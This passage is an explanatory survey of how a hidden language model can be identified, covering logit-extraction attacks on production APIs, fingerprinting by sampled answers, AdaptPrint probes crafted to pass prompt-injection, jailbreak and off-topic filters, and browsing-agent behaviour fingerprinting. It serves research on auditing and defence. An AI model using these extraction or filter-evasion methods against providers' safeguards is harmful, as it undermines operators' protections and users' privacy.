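Programs use a rented model through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns the answer. Some APIs also return log probabilities for the tokens the model wrote and for the most likely alternatives at each point. One of OpenAI's APIs can return up to 20 alternatives per token, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*.

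The same page describes a setting called logit bias. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token. To turn these scores into probabilities, the software raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. With logit bias, the user can first add a number to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding 1 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7, adding 100 practically forces the model to write it, and subtracting 100 practically bans it.

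### One request instead of hundreds

Suppose the counterparty asks for a number from 1 to 10, and the hidden model answers "7" with probability 0.3. If the service returns log probabilities, the counterparty can read the logarithm of 0.3, −1.20, from a single response. Otherwise, it has to ask repeatedly and count how often the answer is "7". After *n* answers, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.3 × 0.7 / *n*), so reducing it to 0.02 takes 0.21 / 0.0004 = 525 answers.

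Rare answers are much harder to measure by counting. If the model gives an answer once in a thousand times, estimating that probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) aims to detect changes to a model from the log probabilities of just one output token, since fine-tuning or compressing a model typically alters all its weights. These log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so a tester has to allow for some noise.

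But identifying a model rarely takes this much precision. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, ten answers to each of five questions were almost always enough to identify it. Log probabilities help most with near-identical models. When Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed copies, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Log probabilities can reveal such compression if the auditor has a genuine copy for comparison. The bicycle seller probably doesn't need to know about the compression, because a compressed copy is likely to haggle much like the original.

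### What researchers extracted in 2024

In March 2024, two teams showed that log probabilities and logit bias together revealed part of a model's internal design (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*; Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*).

Both teams exploited the last step of a model's computation. By then, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of *d* numbers, *h*, where *d* is its hidden width. It multiplies this list by a fixed matrix *W*, which has one row for each of the *v* tokens in the vocabulary, to get the logits *z*:

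*z* = *Wh*

A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096. All 100,000 logits then depend on only 4,096 numbers, so they can't vary independently.

In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden width of one, *h* is a single number. If *W* is (1, 2, 4), the logits are 0.5, 1 and 2 when *h* is 0.5, and 3, 6 and 12 when *h* is 3. The gap between the third logit and the first is always three times the gap between the second and the first. Log probabilities have the same gaps, because converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from each. In another toy model, where *W* is (1, 3, 2), the gap between the third and the first is always half the gap between the second and the first. A single set of log probabilities therefore distinguishes the two models, whatever the prompt, unless *h* is zero.

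A model's possible logits generally form a *d*-dimensional space inside the much larger space of *v* dimensions. To find *d*, Carlini and colleagues collected complete sets of logits for many prompts. The first *d* sets are normally independent, and every later one is a weighted sum of those. Rounding makes these sums slightly inexact, so they counted the singular values that were clearly above zero. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, they estimated *d* to be 2,047, one less than the true width.

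Commercial APIs returned only a few log probabilities at a time, but logit bias allowed the researchers to reconstruct the rest. With an API that returns the top five, they added a large bias *B* to four tokens, which pushed all four into the top five alongside the token that was originally likeliest. Call that reference token *R*. If *y* is the log probability the API returns, the original difference between the logits of token *i* and token *R* is:

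*z*<sub>*i*</sub> − *z*<sub>*R*</sub> = *y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*R*</sub> − *B*

For example, suppose the bias is 20 and the API returns log probabilities of −1 for a rare token and −9 for the reference token. Without the bias, the difference is −1 + 9 − 20 = −12, so the rare token is *e*<sup>−12</sup> times as likely as the reference, or about 1/163,000. Counting sampled answers would almost never reveal such a token. Repeating the process for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per prompt.

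With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models. They found hidden widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered the whole matrix *W* of both, up to an unknown linear transformation, for less than $20. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, but OpenAI asked them not to publish those widths.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for another version. From nearly 6,000 sets of log probabilities, they calculated a width of 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty data could only have made the estimate too high.

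The space itself is a greater risk than its size to an operator trying to hide a model. Finlayson and colleagues took a complete output from one training stage of the small model Pythia 70M. It fitted the space of that stage but not those of the stages just before and after it, or of similar models. A system prompt doesn't prevent a match, because it changes *h* but not *W*, so the counterparty doesn't need to know the prompt. Slight fine-tuning may be enough to avoid a match, however. Mapping the space of one model like GPT-3.5 Turbo for reference would also have cost roughly $400 to $2,700, depending on how consistent the API's outputs were, although anyone could then have reused a published map.

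### How providers restricted access

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. Removing log probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack. A user can raise a token's bias until the model starts to output that token, and the bias needed shows how far its logit was below the top token's. The best version of this method took 3.7 requests per logit, about 15 times as many as with log probabilities. Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that worked without logit bias.

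An operator that runs its own model can also mislead the counterparty about the model's width. Carlini and colleagues made a version of GPT-2 with a width of 768 look 1,024 wide by adding random noise in extra dimensions. The noise was too faint to affect the answers noticeably.

By March 2025, access varied widely, according to a survey of providers' documentation by Cai and colleagues:

| Log probabilities returned | Providers |
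|---|---|
| Top 20 tokens | OpenAI, DeepSeek |
| Top 5 tokens | Anyscale, Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI |
| One token | Together.ai, Cohere |
| None | Anthropic, Mistral, AWS Bedrock, Nebius AI |

No well-known provider returned the complete set, so Cai and colleagues considered the 2024 method impractical for routine audits.

Google then expanded access but later withdrew it for newer models. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced official support for log probabilities from Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. In 2026, the developer J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them, although the older 2.5 Flash did. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that this was intentional for all 3.X models but gave no reason.

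In late 2026, OpenAI still lists log probabilities and logit bias in its documentation, but warns that support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning turned off. All returned the chosen token's log probability. GPT-5.1 also returned alternative tokens, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave server errors when users requested two or more. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 could return 20, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

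Anthropic's service ignores requests for log probabilities and logit bias, according to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, its guide for developers switching from OpenAI. Its newer models also reject temperatures below 1 and treat higher values as 1. Carlini and colleagues suspected that a freely adjustable temperature could reveal logits, so this restriction closes off another possible leak. But it also stops operators from varying the temperature to disguise these models. It also means the seller's rented copy draws its words at the same temperature as the buyer's agent.

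### Identifying a model from single-word answers

A counterparty who can't see log probabilities can still sample the model's answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner tested how well this works with answers about one token long. He wrote 40 questions by putting ten tasks, such as naming a random number, a favorite color or a city, into English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. He asked 165 models each question 30 times, or 15 times for the most expensive models, at a temperature of 1. Collecting the data cost $34.44, or 21 cents per model.

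The models' answers were far from random. On a typical question, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time. When asked in English for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53.

Bruckner compared models using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have identical frequencies and 1 when they have no answers in common. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of frequencies and *M* is their average, it is:

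½ Σ *P*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub>[*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub>[*Q*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)]

If one model answers "7" 80% of the time, another answers "7" 30% of the time, and all other answers are grouped together, the divergence between the two models is 0.19. In the experiment, the median divergence for a single question was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

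The main test checked whether a service runs the model it claims to. Bruckner set the threshold so that the test rejected true claims as often as it accepted false ones. Both error rates were 7.3% with all 40 questions, 10.6% with eight questions (about 120 requests) and 23.3% with one. When the reference answers came from the same model on another company's servers, a genuine match scored better than a false one 88.0% of the time, down from 97.1%.

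An error rate of 7.3% is low enough for checking one claim but too high for picking a model from a long list. If the seller compared a hidden model with all 165 references, about 12 wrong models would pass along with the right one. Choosing the closest reference helps, but Bruckner used that approach only to identify model families, and it found the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

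Parikh did much better at naming the exact model. Parikh asked for one-word answers to different questions, such as "Name a villain", and looked up how often each candidate had given the same answers before. Parikh then added the logarithms of those frequencies and picked the candidate with the highest total. Adding 0.1 to each count prevented one unexpected answer from ruling a model out. With one answer to each of forty questions, the method was right more than nine times in ten, so the counterparty doesn't need anywhere near 525 answers to one question.

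Parikh's test also left the models' reasoning settings at their defaults. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, because their final word doesn't come directly from the token probabilities the method measures. Many current agents use such models.

The counterparty can collect all its samples in a single message. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) identified the right model among 51 in 92.7% of cases from one answer containing 294 whole numbers. Its classifier used which numbers the model produced most often and the order they appeared in. But an operator would easily notice a request for hundreds of numbers in a conversation about a bicycle.

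When an operator withholds log probabilities, identifying the model takes dozens or hundreds of requests instead of one. At the September 2026 price of GPT-6 Sol, even 525 one-token answers to a 60-token request would cost only about 7 cents. A limit on the number of requests could be a bigger obstacle than the price. Hidden instructions would be another obstacle, since neither Bruckner's nor Parikh's main test involved an agent with its own persona and task.

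### Agents that only converse

The bicycle seller never sees the log probabilities, because the buyer's software sends only the finished message, even if the agent's model returns them. Withholding them therefore protects an operator that sells access through an API, but does almost nothing for one whose agent only negotiates. The seller can still estimate probabilities by repeating a multiple-choice question and counting how often the agent chooses each option, as Yan and colleagues do.

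Restrictions by the model's developer make the seller's preparation slightly harder. If a candidate model's API returned log probabilities, one request could replace the 1,000 reference answers that Miao and colleagues collected for each question. But the saving would be small, since Bruckner's cost was only 21 cents per model. For models with public weights, the seller can calculate all the probabilities on its own computer.

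An operator that does offer an API has a more important reason to withhold token probabilities, because they can reveal private information as well as the model's identity. Finlayson and colleagues point to earlier work that reconstructed hidden prompts from a model's probabilities. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), classifiers given only the 20 highest logits did better than chance at predicting details the question was not about. If a shopping agent's instructions include the buyer's $80 limit, leaking that limit would do far more harm than leaking the model's name.

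### What developers lose

Developers use log probabilities to decide when to trust an answer. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer describes using log probabilities to score confidence in answers based on retrieved documents, then having to remove the scores after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Google also recommended log probabilities for classification and for suggesting text as a user types.

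Suddenly withdrawing log probabilities can break working software. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* begins with a developer's report that a classifier requesting the top five log probabilities had stopped working that day. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, another developer describes almost a year of intermittent access.

Someone probing a model can recover some of the withheld information by sampling many answers, but this costs more. If a classifier answers "yes" with probability 0.95, estimating that probability to a standard error of 0.02 takes about 119 answers, compared with one when token probabilities are available. OpenAI's interface can return up to 128 answers per request, where the model supports it, but charges for the tokens in all of them. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns only one answer per request.

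Withholding token probabilities deprives auditors of their most sensitive software test, which benefits dishonest resellers. With complete log probabilities, auditors could even tell what kind of change a provider had made. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that if the logits change but still fit the same space, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably fine-tuned the whole model.

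Removing logit bias affects different users, including developers who use it to block unwanted words or force answers into a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggested letting users ban tokens but not otherwise adjust their scores, which would prevent the attack and preserve some of these uses.

Operators also can't hide Claude or the Gemini 3 models in an ensemble that averages token probabilities, because the models' APIs don't return those probabilities.

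## Screening and rationing suspicious questions

A counterparty that can't see token probabilities has to learn about the model from its answers. The operator can try to prevent this by refusing messages that look like probes or by limiting how many messages anyone may send, but neither defense changes the answers the agent still gives.

### Which probes the filters catch

Probes that aren't normal language are the easiest to catch. Some identification methods use a program to search for a string of characters that makes one model give a particular reply, and the result usually looks like gibberish. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes a filter that uses a small language model to measure how improbable each incoming message is, then blocks the least probable ones. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) reports a similar weakness in inputs designed to show whether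 a provider has tampered with a model. When a detector had information about which method produced these inputs, it rated them more suspicious than ordinary inputs 98.9% to 100% of the time.

Operators need other filters to catch probes in plain English. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng tested three that any operator can install. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 screens for prompt injections, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. The second filter, from OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit, screens for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The third, from the same toolkit, blocks off-topic messages. According to OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, the operator describes the permitted subjects, and a language model judges whether each message falls outside them. The filter blocks the message if the model's confidence meets a threshold, which is 0.7 in OpenAI's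 example.

The researchers ran the filters on the probes of four identification methods: LLMmap, their own AdaptPrint, Model Equality Testing and ZeroPrint. Model Equality Testing, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, statistically compares two samples of answers. ZeroPrint, from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), gives a model short pieces of code to complete, changes a few words in each request, and measures how the answers shift. The table shows how many probes each filter rejected. The totals in the last row are larger because the researchers checked the probes against 18 services, such as a shopping assistant and a museum guide.

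| Filter | LLMmap | Model Equality Testing | ZeroPrint | AdaptPrint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3 of 8 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 48 |
| Jailbreak | 4 of 8 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 48 |
| Off topic | 133 of 144 | 399 of 450 | 112 of 180 | 3 of 54 |

The off-topic filter works well against the three older methods because their questions are the same for every service. ZeroPrint got through more often than the other two, probably because six of the 18 services were for programmers. The filter should also stop many of the everyday requests that LLMmap can use instead of its special probes. For example, a request to name countries that play in the World Cup is off topic for an agent that buys bicycles. Zhang and colleagues found that a filter trained only to recognize known probes does little against ordinary questions.

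### Questions that fit the service

AdaptPrint gets past the off-topic filter because it writes new questions for each service. It gives the service's subject to a language model (Gemini 3 Flash in the experiments), which writes a realistic request with three to five concrete details and some conflict between them. In the shopping example, a customer with little counter space is choosing between two espresso machines. The customer drinks lattes, but their partner wants to experiment with light roasts.

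A question like this is narrow enough that one model will give much the same answer each time, but different models may still weigh the details differently. "Write a romantic poem" would not work because even a single model's poems vary widely, and neither would a question about who won a particular Nobel Prize, because most models give the same answer.

AdaptPrint sends the question to the hidden model and then makes three comparisons with each candidate:

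- **Direct:** The candidate answers the same question, and the program compares the two answers.
- **Continuation:** The program cuts the hidden model's answer at three points and asks the candidate to continue from each one. It then compares the continuations with what the hidden model actually wrote. It picks points where a small local model is confident about the next word, and counts only the two best matches.
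- **Follow-up:** A language model reads the hidden model's answer and writes a natural next question. The hidden model and the candidate both answer it, and the candidate sees the hidden model's first answer as part of the conversation.

The last two comparisons reduce the effect of the operator's secret instructions. The seller doesn't know these instructions, but the agent's first answer already reflects them, so a candidate that starts from that answer gets some of the same context. In a small preliminary test with four models, each model generally assigned higher probabilities to its own earlier answers than the other models did.

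AdaptPrint scores each comparison by averaging two measures of similarity. One is the cosine similarity of the answers' embedding vectors, which measures how close they are in meaning. The other is the Jaccard similarity of their short word sequences, which is the number of sequences in both answers divided by the number in either. If each answer has 100 different sequences and they share 50, the Jaccard similarity is 50/150, or one third. AdaptPrint then adds up each candidate's scores and picks the candidate with the highest total.

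Li, Zhang and Meng tested AdaptPrint on 12 hidden models, each with 18 sets of instructions, and gave it 27 candidates to choose from. With three opening questions, its first guess was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.1% for ZeroPrint, 36.6% for LLMmap, 7.5% for Model Equality Testing and 3.7% for random guessing. The correct model was among AdaptPrint's top three guesses 90.3% of the time.

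The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which had reference answers collected under only one general set of instructions. When they could use references collected under all the other services' instructions, and the list contained only the 12 hidden models, ZeroPrint's accuracy rose to 78.2% and LLMmap's to 57.4%, compared with 87.0% for AdaptPrint. AdaptPrint's main advantage may therefore be that it doesn't need those extra references. It makes 405 requests to the candidates for each hidden model, but the whole process costs about 4.4 cents.

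The researchers counted how many questions the filters rejected but didn't measure accuracy with the filters on. Still, a rejection is only a minor setback for the counterparty, since AdaptPrint can write another question.

### What could still defeat AdaptPrint

The test services gave advice, often at length, but a haggling agent may write only one sentence at a time. "I can offer $60" gives little text to continue or compare. The seller could seek a longer reply, for example by describing two bicycles with different faults and asking which would suit the buyer better. An off-topic filter should let this through because it is a sensible question for a seller to ask.

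Differences in length already cause some of AdaptPrint's mistakes. It did worst on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which often wrote much longer answers as a candidate than as the hidden model. The extra text lowered the Jaccard similarity even when the candidate covered everything in the hidden model's answer. When Li, Zhang and Meng instead measured only how much of the hidden model's answer the candidate covered, AdaptPrint identified MiMo in 13 of 18 cases. But using this measure for every model cut overall accuracy to 32.4%. An operator might be able to cause the same problem deliberately by telling its agent to be brief, but only until the counterparty gives the candidates the same instruction.

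AdaptPrint also assumes that the hidden model stays the same throughout the exchange. Each opening question requires two messages to the agent, so three questions require six. If the operator picks one of two models at random for each message, with equal odds, the chance that all six reach the same model is 2 × (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or about 3%, so the total score would usually combine evidence about both models.

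Scoring each answer separately would avoid some of this confusion, because the direct and continuation comparisons need only one answer. But the seller would lose the benefit of combining questions. Accuracy with a single opening question was between 56% and 66% without switching, and with switching, half of the follow-up questions would reach a different model from the opening question. Li, Zhang and Meng point out that routing by topic should cause less trouble, because the follow-up stays on the same subject, but they leave tests of both kinds of routing to future work.

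### Identification from normal conversation

A counterparty may not need carefully designed questions to identify a model. White and colleagues had a "detective" agent hold normal conversations with agents running on six different models, on 70 topics that included customer support and negotiation. They trained a simple classifier on the agents' words, letter sequences, punctuation and message lengths. The classifier identified the right model 98% of the time from conversations with about five replies each, compared with 17% for random guessing. It even distinguished the two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss with 95% accuracy.

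The bicycle seller should expect lower accuracy. The researchers used ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on most of the data and tests it on the rest, so the test conversations probably involved instructions the classifier had already seen. Their approach also needs about 1,000 labeled conversations for each combination of model and instructions. But an input filter would catch almost none of the detective agent's messages, because a customer might send the same ones.

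White and colleagues developed these methods partly to trace scams. They avoided strange probes because a person monitoring a scam agent could notice the probes and evade the investigation. They also tested their conversation-matching program on messages that suspected scammers sent to a simulated victim on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. Given one pair of conversations with the same scammer account and one pair with different accounts, the program scored the same-account pair higher 96% of the time. Much of this success came from scripted messages that the scammers reused, and the figure fell to 81% when the researchers removed those messages.

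Defenses that hide a shopper's model from a seller would also hide a scammer's model from an investigator, which is a reason to keep identification possible. An investigator who can link conversations may discover that many scams come from one group, and one who can name the model knows which developer might be able to help.

White and colleagues would allow using these methods only on public commercial services and large malicious operations, because an agent's personal instructions might help reveal who its owner is. They would also require investigators to stop if an agent reveals someone's private history. Under those limits, a seller could not identify a private buyer's agent to get a better price.

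### How many questions a limit has to allow

If the operator can't recognize the probes, it can limit the number of messages from each customer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for what such a limit costs the other side. If identification takes *N* messages and each account may send *m*, the cost is:

⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × cost per account + *N* × cost per message + cost of preparing the classifier

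The brackets mean to round up to a whole number of accounts. The table applies this part of the formula to several methods, with limits of 20 and 5 messages per account.

| Method | Messages to the agent | Accounts needed at 20 each | Accounts needed at 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues' classifier | About 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AdaptPrint | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| LLMmap | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Parikh's one-word questions | 40 | 2 | 8 |
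| ZeroPrint | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| Model Equality Testing | 250 | 13 | 50 |

Suppose an account costs $2 to set up and allows 20 messages. ZeroPrint would then cost the bicycle seller at least $20, which might be more than the identification is worth in an $80 sale, while AdaptPrint would cost about $2. The limit therefore works against statistical tests that need many messages, such as ZeroPrint or the 250-request audit by Miao and colleagues, but not against methods that need only a handful, such as the three learned probes used in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*.

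A negotiation may easily take a dozen messages, more than several of these methods need, so a message limit low enough to stop those methods would also cut the negotiation short.

Very short conversations make identification harder. When White and colleagues' program compared three replies from each conversation, it ranked a same-agent pair above a different-agent pair 87% of the time. This fell to about 82% with two replies and 69% with one. Limiting reply length had less effect. The figure was 92% with a maximum of 150 tokens per reply and 89% with a maximum of 50.

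The operator could instead refuse repeated questions. ZeroPrint normally sends each of ten questions 20 times, because random variation in the answers hides the pattern it needs. In a test comparing related pairs of models with unrelated ones, it ranked the related pair higher 72% of the time when it sent each question 20 times, but only 61% when it sent each question once. Chance is 50%. But a counterparty can get around a ban on exact repeats by rewording the questions. *One Token Is Enough* points out that a request such as "name a random color" has endless rewordings and translations, and that an auditor can mix them into ordinary messages.

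Limits are more useful for hiding other details than for hiding which model is running. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, identified the software and processors that run a model from tiny rounding differences in its calculations. This took at least 113 prompts when the model always chose its most likely next word. When word choice was random, they also had to repeat each prompt, and accuracy leveled off only after about 10 to 20 repeats. They call rate limits the easiest defense to deploy without making the service much less useful, but warn that a counterparty can spread its prompts over several accounts.

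### Several accounts and repeated dealings

There is good evidence that people will open large numbers of accounts when the information is valuable enough. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, so that they could train their own models on its answers. That is about 670 exchanges per account, more than enough for any method in the table. Identifying a model takes far fewer exchanges than training one, and a seller may already have several accounts for legitimate reasons.

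*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) says that honest outside auditors will also need to vary their accounts, locations and patterns of use so that providers can't recognize them. Strict account checks would therefore make it harder to catch a provider that secretly changes its model.

Sellers can also pool what they learn. If an operator runs all its shopping agents on one model, a single seller can identify it and tell the others. A marketplace that carries the messages can already see thousands of negotiations without asking any questions, so limiting each seller's questions has no effect on what the marketplace can observe.

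A limit on questions per sale also doesn't help for long if the same parties keep meeting. If the operator's agent answers only two general questions per sale, that is still enough for one AdaptPrint question and its follow-up. One such exchange identified the model 56% to 66% of the time, two exchanges 75.5%, and three 80.6%. A firm that deals with the agent three times could therefore identify the model as often as a firm facing no limit, provided the operator keeps the same model. The operator could cap the total number of questions from all customers, but then anyone could use up the allowance and leave honest customers without answers.

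### How Chatbot Arena protects its models' names

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, is a well-documented example of a service that tries to keep models anonymous. A visitor enters a prompt, two models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Someone who can recognize a model can therefore vote for it whenever it appears.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* showed that, for most models tested, a simple classifier that counted words could tell the model's answers from other models' answers more than 95% of the time (chance is 50%). Preparing the classifier cost about $440. The leaderboard site already had rate limits and software to block bots and detect malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated visitors). The researchers also proposed ignoring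 votes on prompts that someone had already used, which they estimated would add about $2.20 to the cost of each dishonest vote.

The site also discards votes when an answer reveals a model's name. This protects the ranking but doesn't keep the name secret. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers asked models on the site "Who are you?" and identified the companies behind 64 that hadn't been publicly released. They couldn't identify the companies behind another 14. Discarding a vote afterwards doesn't help in a negotiation, so an operator that wants to hide its model has to block the answer itself.

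### What honest customers lose

A real customer could have asked the three AdaptPrint questions that the off-topic filter rejected, so the filter may also block legitimate users. Three in 54 is 5.6%, although with so few questions the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 15%. If each message in a 12-message negotiation had a 5.6% chance of rejection, about half of all negotiations would include at least one rejection. Short offers may be easier to recognize as on topic, but a seller who asks whether the courier can manage stairs might be refused.

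False alarms matter even more when probes are rare. The filter catches about 92% of LLMmap probes, but if only one message in 1,000 is such a probe and the filter rejects 5.6% of honest messages, it will reject about 60 honest messages for every probe it stops. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, described high false-alarm rates as a weakness of existing off-topic filters. A higher confidence threshold would reduce false alarms but let more probes through.

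Message limits have a similar trade-off. The researchers who studied Chatbot Arena suggest basing the limit on how many messages honest users normally send, such as the median. But a limit at the median would cut off up to half of honest users before they had finished. In a negotiation, a message limit also creates a deadline. A seller who knows that the buyer's agent stops after ten messages can refuse to move until the tenth and then make a final offer. If the agent walks away, the buyer may miss a deal on a bicycle that both sides would have accepted at $65.

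The filter also has to check every message. NVIDIA reports that the first filter in its own toolkit adds about half a second on average and that further ones add little. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reports median times of 1.2 to 4.0 seconds for another check in the Guardrails toolkit, depending on which model runs it.

The operator can hide much of this delay by running the check while the agent writes its reply. If the first words would normally appear after 0.5 seconds and the last after 3, a check that takes 1.5 seconds delays the first words by a second but doesn't delay the complete reply. The operator still pays for the replies it throws away, and a slower check would delay every message.

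## Disguising the actions and timing of a browsing agent

Operators can screen and ration the messages a counterparty sends, but a website can study a visiting agent without sending it any. When a shopping agent types a search, scrolls through the results, opens a few pages and puts something in the cart, the site's owner can record each step and look for patterns typical of a particular model.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this on 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several small open models. The agents either answered questions by searching Wikipedia or looked on Amazon for products that matched a description, stopping before checkout. The tasks came from four datasets, two for each site. All 14 models ran in the same harness, Midscene.js. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and turns its outputs into actions. Midscene.js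 showed the model a screenshot, prompted it for the next action, and carried out the click, scroll or typing.

A script in each page recorded clicks, keypresses, scrolls and page changes to the millisecond. The researchers reduced each visit to 41 numbers, such as the wait before the first action, the average pause between clicks, the spread of clicks across the screen and the share of clicks that landed on links. Their best classifier, which combines many small decision trees, used only these numbers and not the browser's description of itself, which an operator can easily fake.

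They scored the classifier with F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of a model's visits that the classifier attributes to that model. Precision is the share of all visits attributed to a model that actually came from it.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model makes 75 of the test visits, and the classifier attributes 60 of them to it, along with 20 visits by other models. Recall is then 60/75, or 0.80, precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and F1 is 0.77.

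F1 was 0.96 for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of Wikipedia questions. The lowest F1 was 0.45, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one set of shopping tasks. The average over all models and datasets was 0.75, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing.

The site identifies the model more accurately as it records more events, with average F1 rising from 0.27 after 10 events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Each keypress counts as an event, so typing "folding bicycle" takes 15, and the first few events probably show little more than a search. An agent that follows a direct link to one product and then leaves would give the site much less data.

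Choosing a stronger or weaker model doesn't help the operator hide. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the most questions correctly on one Wikipedia dataset (88%), and the F1 score for identifying it was 0.69. UI-TARS, a small model built for operating screens, answered 3% correctly, and its F1 score was 0.90. Across all 14 models, the researchers found no significant relationship between how accurately a model answered and how reliably it could be identified.

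The counterparty needs training data from its own site, because a classifier trained on Wikipedia visits scored only 0.30 on Amazon visits, and one trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia. A marketplace can collect this data by sending its own agents through its pages. The visits for the whole experiment took about three days to collect and cost $2,890 in fees for rented models. Less than a third of the training visits would have been almost enough. The bicycle seller can't put a script on somebody else's marketplace, so the danger comes mainly from the marketplace itself and from shops with their own sites. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that such a site could show one model a page written to mislead it, while every other visitor sees the normal page.

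### Random delays

The classifier relied most on how much an agent's pauses varied, how long it waited between clicks and how soon it made its first move. The obvious defense is for the harness to wait a random time before each action.

Lugoloobi and colleagues drew each delay uniformly at random between zero and a maximum. As they raised the maximum, F1 fell sharply for a classifier trained on visits without delays. When they retrained it on delayed visits, as an adaptive counterparty would, it recovered most of the lost performance on all four datasets. The retrained classifier gave more weight to where the agent clicked, how often it clicked links, and how often it pressed keys such as Enter instead of letters.

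It also kept using some of the timing, because random delays only partly hide a model's pace. Suppose one model pauses for 3 seconds on average and another for 4. Uniformly random delays of up to 5 seconds add 2.5 seconds to both averages, making them 5.5 and 6.5. A single delay has a standard deviation of 5/√12, or 1.44 seconds, but the average of 40 delays has a standard deviation of only 1.44/√40, or 0.23 seconds. The one-second difference between the models is more than four times as large, so it would still be detectable over a visit of 40 actions, unless the models' own pauses are very irregular.

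Those 40 delays would add 40 × 2.5 = 100 seconds on average, and nearly always between 80 and 120. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that browsing agents typically took up to three minutes to book a flight, shop or post on a forum on a test website. The delays would lengthen a three-minute task to 4 minutes 40 seconds. Waiting uses no extra tokens, but somebody else may buy the bicycle in the meantime. A harness may also have a time limit. The one in Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiment stopped each task after 300 seconds, and the delays would use up a third of that.

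A fixed rhythm would hide more than random delays would. If the harness carried out one action exactly every eight seconds, the pauses would reveal something about the model only when it needed more than eight seconds. For a model that normally takes four seconds per action, this would add 160 seconds over 40 actions.

Nobody seems to have tested a fixed rhythm against these classifiers, but another experiment by Lugoloobi and colleagues suggests that a site with a short list of candidates could still often identify the model without timing information. On three open models, where chance is about 0.33, a classifier that used only the content of the actions scored between 0.70 and 0.73, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for one that used only timing.

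The same experiment tested whether the classifier was just recognizing the software that ran the models. The researchers ran each model with both vLLM and SGLang, and a classifier trained on visits with one program still scored 0.83 to 0.84 on visits with the other. An operator that hosts its own model therefore gains little by changing this software.

### A prescribed browsing procedure

The content of the actions also identifies the model, so the operator can try to make every model act alike. Lugoloobi and colleagues replaced the shopping instruction with a fixed procedure. The agent had to start with one short search, open relevant results in the order shown, check the buyer's requirements on the product pages, avoid going back unless necessary, take one action at a time, and stop once the best match was in the cart. They tested this with four open models on one of the two Amazon datasets,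 using a different harness, Browser Use.

| Classifier trained on | F1 with the original instruction | F1 with the fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Fixed procedure | not reported | 0.955 |
| Half of each | 0.889 | 0.910 |

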